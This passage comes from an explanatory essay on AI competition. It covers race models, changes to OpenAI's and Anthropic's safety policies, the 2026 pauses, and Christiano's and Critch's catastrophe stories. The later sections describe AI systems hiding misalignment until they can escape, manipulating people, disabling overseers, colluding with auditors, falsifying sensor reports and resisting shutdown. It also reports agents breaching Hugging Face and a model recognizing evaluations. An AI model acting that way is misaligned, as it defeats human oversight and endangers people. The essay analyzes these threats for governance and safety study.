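3. If the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, its AI is now more likely to fail. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

If µ is less than *en*, the equilibrium is *s* = µ/(*en*), where the gain and the loss balance, and the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*). Otherwise, every team takes full precautions.

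When two teams are complete enemies (*e* = 1) and µ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, which leads to a 50 percent chance of disaster and an average payoff of 0.25 per team. This is a trap in the same sense as the lake, because if both had chosen total safety, each would still have won half the time and its average payoff would have been 0.5.

The result changes when teams learn more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, because they have the least chance of winning safely. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team always wins, but how safe it can be depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. Suppose the leader's AI would succeed with probability *s*. To overtake, the second team must be less safe than the leader by more than Δ, so its own AI would succeed with a probability of at most *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth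 *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader can be this safe without tempting the second team to overtake, so a leader with a small lead has to take large risks.

Putting µ = 1 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
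| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case. Ignorance is always safest, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They thought real AI research in 2013 was close to the ignorant case, because teams knew their resources but nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Developers now publish their scores on shared tests, so they have probably moved away from it.

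Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. When µ is large, private knowledge is safer, because a reckless team wins only if all the teams are weak, which is very unlikely. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind, which is much more likely.

More teams usually mean more danger, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, extra teams make it more likely that at least one of them is strong enough to win safely. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, for example, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. More recent research at the University of Chicago supports the main finding, and the headline of the Harris School of Public Policy's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General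 Intelligence Less Safe* is right to say "can". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with general human-level ability.)

Armstrong and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the danger, such as merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research toward methods where shortcuts bring little advantage. They also suggest that secrecy about capabilities could sometimes help, though they admit that it makes trust harder to build. The harmful information in their model concerns how capable the teams are. Openness about safety could still help everyone, because a team that wanted to make a deal would need to know how careful its rivals were being.

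### When there is a next round

Both of these games happen only once, and competition can reward restraint if rivals meet again. Suppose the two developers play the game with a 2 percent risk repeatedly, and each stays careful until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. The first to rush gets 7 instead of 5 in that round, but 1 instead of 5 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, staying careful is at least as good as rushing when *d* is at least (4 − *pL*)/(4 + *pL*), which here is one third. Most companies value next year at least that highly.

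Mutual restraint is harder to sustain when the risk looks small. The punishment for rushing is that both sides run the extra risk from then on, so it deters less when they think that risk is minor. At a risk of half a percent, the required fraction rises to about 0.78.

Economists have known for decades that repeated play can sustain cooperation, and Dasdan summarizes the usual requirements. Players must be patient, they must be able to see what the others did, and the game must have no known end. He thinks AI development doesn't meet these requirements. Developers do release one model after another and study their competitors' releases, so part of the race looks like a repeated game. But outsiders can't easily see whether a company skipped a safety test. And if developers believe that the first to build AGI will win for good, they expect a last round. Nobody can punish a developer after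 that round, so each has a reason to rush in it. If they all foresee this, the threat of punishment no longer deters rushing in the round before, and cooperation can break down in each earlier round in turn.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, offer another reason why selfish competition might defeat itself. An AI system that exploits other people's habits gives them a reason to change those habits, and the more capable the system, the stronger that reason. They imagine three rival booking systems that reserve tables they may not use, to secure seats for their customers. Each system performs its task perfectly, but restaurants respond by overbooking, prices surge, and hundreds of people go hungry next to empty tables.

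The story describes the damage well, but it doesn't show that a booking system would benefit from restraint. If one system stopped making phantom reservations, its customers would be the first to go without a table. Trivedi and colleagues argue for designing and testing AI among counterparts that adapt, but they don't claim that this approach will be commercially successful.

Calvano and colleagues found that pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without explicit communication. That is cooperation between competitors, and customers pay for it. Two AI developers could likewise cooperate to keep prices up or regulators out while still competing on speed.

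### What the models leave out

The teams in the precipice model know exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are, because each chooses its own probability of disaster. Real developers disagree about that probability, and in the two-developer game, raising it from 2 to 5 percent removed the trap. The model is therefore useful for understanding rivalry, but it leaves out self-deception, even though a developer under pressure to ship has an obvious motive to believe the lower figure.

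All the teams also start with the same prospects and feel the same enmity. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity and uncertainty about safety as possible refinements. Inequality matters because it can remove the shared interest in stopping. Suppose that in the two-developer game one company is so far ahead that it gets 8 when both rush, and that the risk is 1 percent. After subtracting the expected loss from a catastrophe, it gets 6 from the race, compared with 5 if both are careful and split the prize equally. The weaker company expects nothing from the race and would want a deal, but the leader would refuse because it does better by racing.

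These models also give no role to anyone outside the race. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the precipice model on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that teams may need a certain amount of safety just to build something that works in the real world. If customers avoid unreliable products, caution can raise a developer's score, and in some industries competition has improved safety. But this covers only failures that customers can see and that happen before it is too late to switch supplier. If a system behaved well for years and then failed catastrophically, customers would have had no reason to avoid it until then.

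In the model, each team is a single decision-maker that carries out its own plan. In a real company, the people who want to launch and the people who want to wait may report to different managers, and the company may end up taking a level of risk that its chief executive never chose. A model also can't show whether competition actually leads developers to give up precautions, because that is a question about their conduct.

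## Do AI developers relax their safety rules when rivals press them?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each rewritten their safety rules to account for what competitors do. In the second half of 2026, both also paused valuable work for safety reasons without waiting for the other to agree. Competitive pressure explains the rewritten rules more easily than the pauses.

Most of the evidence that rivalry weakens safety rules concerns companies' promises rather than their precautions. A company can weaken a promise about future models while taking as much care as before with its existing models.

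### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets rules for models that could do severe harm. OpenAI rates a model High if it makes existing routes to such harm much easier, and Critical if it opens new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

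Under the full text, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It must then judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly admit that it is lowering them. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to back that up, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarizes the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out all of these conditions.

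The clause is based on marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds. If a criminal can get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little by refusing to help. But the framework also covers models that cause harm on their own because they are misaligned. The argument fails for these models, because a rival's uncontrolled system doesn't make OpenAI's any safer, and a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger. The clause applies to whole areas of capability and doesn't separate misuse from misalignment.

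It also gives the least careful developer a lot of influence. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on some scale and a competitor releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 3. OpenAI could then go down to 4 and still be more protective than the competitor. The condition about overall risk should limit this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

Competitors' conduct also affects OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. This comparison is a routine part of the review, and OpenAI must make a public admission only when it formally lowers its requirements.

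Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that it came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The shorter reviews are a more direct sign of pressure than the clause, which shows only that OpenAI expected it and wanted room to respond. When one of its own models approached the Critical level in 2026, OpenAI tightened its requirements.

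### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the first version defined levels of capability and the protections that each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. (GovAI is a research center for AI governance.)

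Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment from version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026. The company now promises to publish safety roadmaps and to issue risk reports every three to six months. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition, according to a secondhand summary of the interview, AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026).

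This is the clearest case for the race mechanism, because a senior figure gave competition as the reason for withdrawing a safety promise. But the promise was weaker than it looked. An Anthropic employee, giving personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The employee admits that readers could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

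Anthropic's pledge had always depended on its rivals, which makes its February 2026 retreat fit the race mechanism better, even if one could argue that the company gave up very little. Anthropic had hoped that others would copy the pledge, reserved the right to retreat if they didn't, and then retreated. Its rivals did copy part of the idea, though written thresholds spread much more widely than promises to stop at them. GovAI notes that policies of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

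Investors may also have influenced the change. Anthropic sold shares to the public nine months later, and a firm pledge to stop training would have been awkward to explain to buyers. This is a guess, but pressure from investors would also be a form of competition, for capital instead of customers. Fear that a court would enforce the pledge is a less plausible explanation, because Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California's law, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog thezvi.

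The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026, compared with four in the policy's first 20 months. The policy still includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Frequent revision can make rules stricter as well as looser, but outsiders can't rely much on a rule that the company changes every few weeks.

### What the employees signed

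In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. The statement says that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Several signatories help to set the pace of AI development, including Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, Kaplan, Pachocki of OpenAI, the chief scientist of Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

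Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This is good evidence of how insiders see their situation, but weaker evidence that the pressure has changed any particular decision, because the statement mentions no skipped test or rushed release. The signatories also have a reason to prefer this explanation, since it blames the situation and not their managers.

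The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

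Common knowledge could free the people in Alexander's country of electric shocks, but it could not save his polluted lake, where each fish farmer profits by polluting whatever the others do. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations says he thinks the companies see their own situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage.

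### Pauses that nobody required

OpenAI then slowed down alone. Early in August 2026 it announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in hacking, a few weeks after agents running on another of its models broke into Hugging Face. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and stopped many Astra and cybersecurity projects until they could meet a tougher security standard.

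Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, set no end date for the pause. She said that staff could not resume this work until the training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring takes about 20 percent more computing power. The monitoring may be a larger sacrifice than the pause, because it will use that extra computing power for as long as OpenAI keeps it.

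Anthropic also held back some of its work. Its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused partly because its own rules require safeguards for a Critical model during development. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update those rules before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting them in mid-August 2026, and on September 1 it declared in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model later that month. Rodriguez says outside testers had told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognized about half of the tests as tests. On her account, the pause improved security but did not settle the most important question, whether Astra was safe.

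OpenAI stopped again in September, pausing training and testing of its most powerful models. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI says it did so despite losing ground to competitors. On September 28 it halted the rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it had to balance the model's ability against unauthorized behavior.

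These decisions count against the simplest version of the race story, in which no company gives up an advantage unless its rivals do the same. But they all came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, which left OpenAI facing possible lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and withholding it may cost less than selling it. OpenAI maintained that the changes were part of a broader tightening and not only a reaction to the break-in. Both explanations could be true, and the record is not enough to tell how much each mattered.

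OpenAI gave up a release when it shelved GPT-6.1, but it did not end the line of models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that by the end of November, OpenAI had already rated a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, High in self-improvement.

### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

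He proposed that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which would disadvantage it least if nobody else took it.

Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to Martin, and OpenAI later made the same commitment about evaluators. This gives some support to what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies copy a competitor's good practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei (2026) described one way this works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up essay from the end of November. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they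 turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies take much more interest in the practice.

But a safety practice can weaken as more companies adopt it. Mowshowitz says neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because laboratories have trade secrets to protect. Amodei admits that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are too low to justify the extra speed.

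In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, which gives better alignment and better protection against theft of the model as the two main reasons. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

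This is harder to reconcile with the view that competition weakens safety than OpenAI's pauses are, because no emergency forced it. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security and planned to move more than 100 others. But protecting a model from thieves also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, and the company could afford to wait because it had just raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record.

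WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. This may not show that investors reward caution, because the rise may have had nothing to do with the essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* says the essay appeared on Monday night, which would be after trading closed. AI shares had fallen after the September essay.

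According to Diario TI, Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, which Amodei admits is much shorter. The difference between the wait he wants for everyone and the one Anthropic has adopted alone gives a rough idea of how much competition matters to the company. He also describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

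Critics doubt that even the longer wait would be enough. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Recent figures support his concern. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, a year at that speed would bring about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind this estimate for commercial reasons, so competition limited what outsiders could check.

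Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. If so, Anthropic slowed itself a little while working against rules that would have slowed every company. That is hard to blame on competition, because a rule that binds all companies doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage. Bullock concludes that Anthropic wants to race with as little oversight as possible. Amodei has since promised to make strong legislation one of his top priorities, and Bullock says he would be glad to see it.

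Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition for market share is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown. A general slowdown tends to keep companies in their current order, which benefits the leader. Amodei may be sincere and still benefit, and a company that was behind might find the same proposal much harder to accept.

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, under which developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI wants shared thresholds so that careful companies don't suffer commercially. The proposal would rely on standards that companies agree among themselves, but competition law restricts agreements between competitors and can therefore make it harder for them to slow down together. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust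 Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) is a guide to reducing the legal risk, and Amodei also says that some forms of coordination would need government support.

### How much would slowing cost?

The race mechanism and the claim that the United States can't slow down because of China both depend on how much a careful developer loses. In late 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published an estimate that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six or seven months, and would trail by 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow the Americans so closely.

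The leading US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The think tank IFP estimated from past trends that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It also estimated that Chinese companies recover about six and a half months of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

ChinaTalk's author thinks the true benefit of following is somewhat larger, because a company that waits a few months can buy the same training data much more cheaply, read about techniques others have already proven, or steal secrets. The author calls this drafting, after the way a cyclist rides behind the leader to save energy.

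Suppose that the United States limited its companies' computing power. A cut costs less than one might expect, because each step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each halving costs about three and a quarter. What remains of the lead depends on how drafting responds:

| US computing power kept | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if drafting always wins back 6.5 months | Lead if drafting always wins back half |
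|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |

These figures are only a rough extension of IFP's estimate, but they are consistent with ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. They also show that the conclusion depends on the size of the cut.

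Delaying releases would work differently. If US companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy during that time, so the gap might stay the same or even grow. But US companies would keep developing stronger models internally. Extra testing time protects the public from a bad release but does little about a system that becomes dangerous inside the laboratory.

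Several assumptions could be wrong. The research group Epoch calculates the seven-month lag from models' public release dates. American companies often hold their best models back for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead. The value of distillation may also be changing. Anthropic says its new defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defenses hold, China falls further behind and the United States can slow down with less risk to its lead. The defenses are weakest in programming, where a customer can still see each action the model takes. Programming is also where Chinese models are closest to American ones, and it is the most important skill for automating AI research.

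A single company has much less room to delay than the country does. If its nearest American rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half of its lead. The same delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese models that are six to 12 months behind. American companies considering a short pause therefore have more to fear from one another than from China, and a rule that bound all of them would remove most of the competitive disadvantage without a treaty. ChinaTalk adds that the companies would still lose some revenue under such a rule, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

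Rodriguez expects that a company pausing alone will lose more ground in the future than it would today. If OpenAI stops for a month now, its competitors gain about a month. If a competitor's AI could do all of the research, with thousands of copies working day and night, the competitor might gain several months' worth of progress in that month and keep speeding up. Nobody knows whether research would accelerate that much. METR's estimate implies that part of this effect has already appeared at Anthropic, where a six-week delay now loses about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

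## How do the stories of catastrophe differ between the two camps?

The events of 2026 show how companies behave under pressure over weeks and months, but not how such pressure might end in extinction. Researchers in both camps therefore write stories that lead from a world like today's to a catastrophe. These stories are not forecasts. Christiano, who has written several, says that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely. They are useful because a reader can ask which steps could have gone differently.

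### One system takes over

In the best-known technical story, a laboratory trains a system that goes through a fast takeoff while the rest of the world looks much as it does now. Training has left the system with a goal its developers did not intend. In outer misalignment, the developers rewarded the wrong thing, for instance output when they wanted prosperity, and the system pursues output regardless of the harm. In inner misalignment, the system learned some other goal that happened to earn the same rewards during training. Either way, the system probably understands what people want but pursues something else.

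The system behaves well while people can still switch it off. Then it escapes, or persuades someone to release it, and uses hacking, manipulation or a new weapon to disable anyone who could interfere. Competition may explain why the laboratory hurried, but it has little effect on the rest of the story, because the system wins before rivals or governments can respond.

Some technical stories need no such jump. Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* considers a training method close to current practice, in which a model learns many tasks, from programming to forecasting, through human feedback and other measures of performance. It concludes that if companies race ahead with this method, AI systems are more likely than not to take over, possibly by force, unless people make specific efforts to prevent it. So even this technical argument assumes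 a race, although the danger comes from the training.

### Christiano's slow and sudden endings

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes two ways things could go wrong if nobody solves intent alignment, both in a society that already relies on many AI systems. He rejects the picture of a malicious machine that surprises its creators, although he says he would expect something closer to it if takeoff were fast enough.

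Christiano's slow catastrophe starts with the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages make Bob vote for Alice, but Bob can't find out that way whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes people much better at pursuing the measurable goals, so Christiano expects the gap to widen. In his story, police forces use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first this means less crime, but eventually it means hiding failures and intimidating people who complain.

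People notice such problems and fix them for a while, by improving the measures or banning the worst manipulation. Later the problems become too complicated for people to fix, so they hand the work over to systems that also pursue measurable goals. People may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Humanity may survive, but it no longer has much influence over where society is going.

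The sudden ending starts with how developers select systems. Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that sought only influence would also score well, since doing its job is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He worries because many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But developers improve systems gradually, so they might get the goal roughly right before any system became capable enough to fake it.

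In Christiano's story, influence-seeking systems are hard to remove once they exist. Giving more power to systems that seem honest rewards them for seeming honest. An automated company may occasionally steal its customers' money, but people who deal promptly with small failures may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them change course. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. This puts other systems in conditions they never met in training, and the failures spread. The influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from keeping what they control than from cooperating. People could rebuild after an ordinary breakdown, but here they would face powerful systems that they probably couldn't get rid of. Christiano also describes a version without a visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

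His later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), explains how repeated repairs could make things look safe until the end:

1. AI systems run factories, design weapons and choose investments. People can no longer judge a factory design by inspecting it, so they judge by results.
2. Some systems cheat. A financial adviser puts clients into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and in a war game drones let the enemy take a city while sending out reports that all is well.
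3. Developers penalize any fraud that comes to light later. They also add cameras, satellites and auditors who check the auditors.
4. The systems learn to avoid anything that would ever produce a bad report. For years this is almost the same as avoiding harm.
5. Machines come to build and maintain most of the sensors, and people can't tell real warnings from false ones.
6. The machines take over the sensors and data centers, fill the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

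People could have shut the system down for much of this period, but no country does so alone because it would become militarily irrelevant, as good forecasts from its own AI systems show. Christiano calls the disaster an alignment failure, though his story contains most of the pressures in the coordination-centered view. He thinks alignment will probably be easier and the outcome better than in the story, but he also expects society to be less competent.

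### The Production Web

Critch's main story, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, begins with several firms selling software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff directly, and companies that don't automate fall behind. Within a few years most of the leading companies have replaced their workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

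The automated companies then trade mainly with one another. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities, and factories that can build almost anything, form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They stop using banks because banks are too slow, so auditors lose the paper trail. Meanwhile people receive an abundance of cheap goods. This makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off.

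By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, though nobody in the story intends to kill anyone.

Critch and Russell changed the companies' goals and the ending when they retold the story in 2023. In the original, each company's goal was roughly to maximize production in its own industry. In the retelling, the software has learned to pursue a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status by imitating human business leaders. This is easier to believe, since shareholders rarely want output for its own sake, but many executives do pursue size and status. The new ending leaves people a choice about how and when to shut the companies down, though even in the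 best case a shutdown brings decades of hardship and possibly famine. Critch and Russell compare humanity to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and then have to protect the trees.

Critch also wrote a fast version, in which a company releases free bargaining software that others use to set up automated trading organizations. Dozens exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. By the end of the first year, their robots are building 100,000 free houses a day, so most people are delighted and governments are slow to object. In the second year, the organizations cover the Earth with factories, each of which produces five more factories a day until its materials run out.

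His Flash War, in which a false alarm sets off automatic retaliation between two countries, is faster still. He notes that a war could also kill everyone slowly, if each side reluctantly kept building deadlier robots to hunt the other's citizens.

### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

Critch uses these stories to illustrate what he calls robust agent-agnostic processes. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter much who leads, since the group will still arrive if one person falls back and another takes over.

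A process like this usually has a control loop, meaning feedback that corrects departures from the path. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on whenever the room gets too cold. In the Production Web, the feedback is competition. A company that keeps human managers becomes slower than its rivals and loses business, so it either automates or shrinks. Critch warns against treating the process as a creature with its own intentions.

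He tells the same story three times because of the control loop, and it ends the same way each time. In the first version, companies automate management before engineering. In the second, they start with engineering, using software that writes code. The third changes the role of banks and governments. Some banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries loosen their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

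If the process is this robust, aligning or closing any one company would not be enough. Critch argues that changing the competition itself may be easier than changing one company, just as it can be easier to persuade a whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member to leave. He doesn't think all such processes are bad, and would like to see one that protects people, such as a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

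The three versions explain the idea well but provide no evidence for it, because Critch chose all three endings. They would be evidence only if real-world competition were strong enough to produce the same result each time. One reader who admires the post objected that Critch assumes companies always make the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for years, and customers may refuse to deal with fully automated ones. The pauses of 2026 don't settle the matter, since a leading company can lose a few weeks and still keep its lead.

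### The stories side by side

Perfect alignment, in the last column, does not rule out mistakes.

| Story | Who acts | What goes wrong first | Does anyone intend it? | How fast? | Would perfect alignment of each system stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | One AI system | Training gives it the wrong goal | The system does | Days to months | Yes |
| *What failure looks like*, slow ending | Many systems and the institutions that use them | Systems pursue what people can measure | No | Gradual, with no clear turning point | Mostly, though a firm could still use an obedient system to mislead its customers |
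| *What failure looks like*, sudden ending | Many influence-seeking systems | Training rewards systems that only appear cooperative | The systems do, once people can no longer recover | A long build-up, then rapid collapse | Yes |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Many systems, including automated auditors | Systems learn to avoid bad reports, not harm | The systems do, to keep the reports good | About three years | Yes |
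| Production Web | Automated companies | Companies give up human control to keep pace with rivals | No | Years | Christiano thinks so; Critch doesn't |
| Fast Production Web | Automated trading organizations | They spread before governments respond | No | About two years | Disputed for the same reasons |
| Flash War | Two states and their detection systems | A false alarm | Both intend the threat, but neither intends the war | Almost at once | No |

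The two camps agree about the top row, where the outcome depends on the goals of one system. They should also be able to agree about the Flash War as Critch wrote it, since an obedient detector can still malfunction. They disagree mainly about the Production Web.

### Would an aligned company turn on its shareholders?

In the discussion under Critch's post, Christiano asked why any company would try to maximize production if its AI served its shareholders. He agreed that an aligned company would automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but said it would then use the proceeds as its owners wished. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard at securing them as it had at building factories, and would warn the board about what was coming. Christiano added that Critch's argument seemed to apply equally to people who trade with one another,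 yet they mostly produce things that somebody wants.

Critch answered by describing an automated chief executive. At first it meets regularly with the board, and the directors correct its course. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop running their companies this way, but they can't agree to stop, partly because of competition law.

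Christiano replied that this AI is simply misaligned. If somebody takes your property and won't return it when you ask, he is disloyal, even if you could have prevented it by checking on him daily. He thought alignment research tries to prevent this kind of behavior, and that an AI that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting from what they really want is a textbook example.

Critch and Christiano were partly disagreeing about the word "alignment". Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is dangerous to treat a nearly aligned system as fully aligned. A system that acts as its owner would wish 99.99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of making no mistakes in 10,000 independent decisions, and practically no chance in a million. But this calculation matters only if small errors add up and nobody corrects them. Christiano agreed that alignment comes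 in degrees but said this case was nowhere near the borderline.

Christiano is more convincing about the ending. Obedient systems are enough to explain the first half of the story, in which hurried boards give up control. But a company whose AI was still trying to help its owners would not keep its factories running after they asked it to stop. Critch's version with the automated banks comes closer to a catastrophe without misalignment, because governments can shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.

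Critch also described how people could cause the drift themselves. Suppose two societies both want to preserve human values, but a group within one of them cares mainly about efficiency and power. The group's companies grow faster and give that society an advantage, so the other society lets a similar group develop. Each group's AI does exactly what the group wants. The changes are too small to alarm national leaders until the groups are too strong to stop. Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would outcompete people who also invest but want a good future. Critch replied that the easiest way to gain influence is often to copy or invest in the power-seekers.

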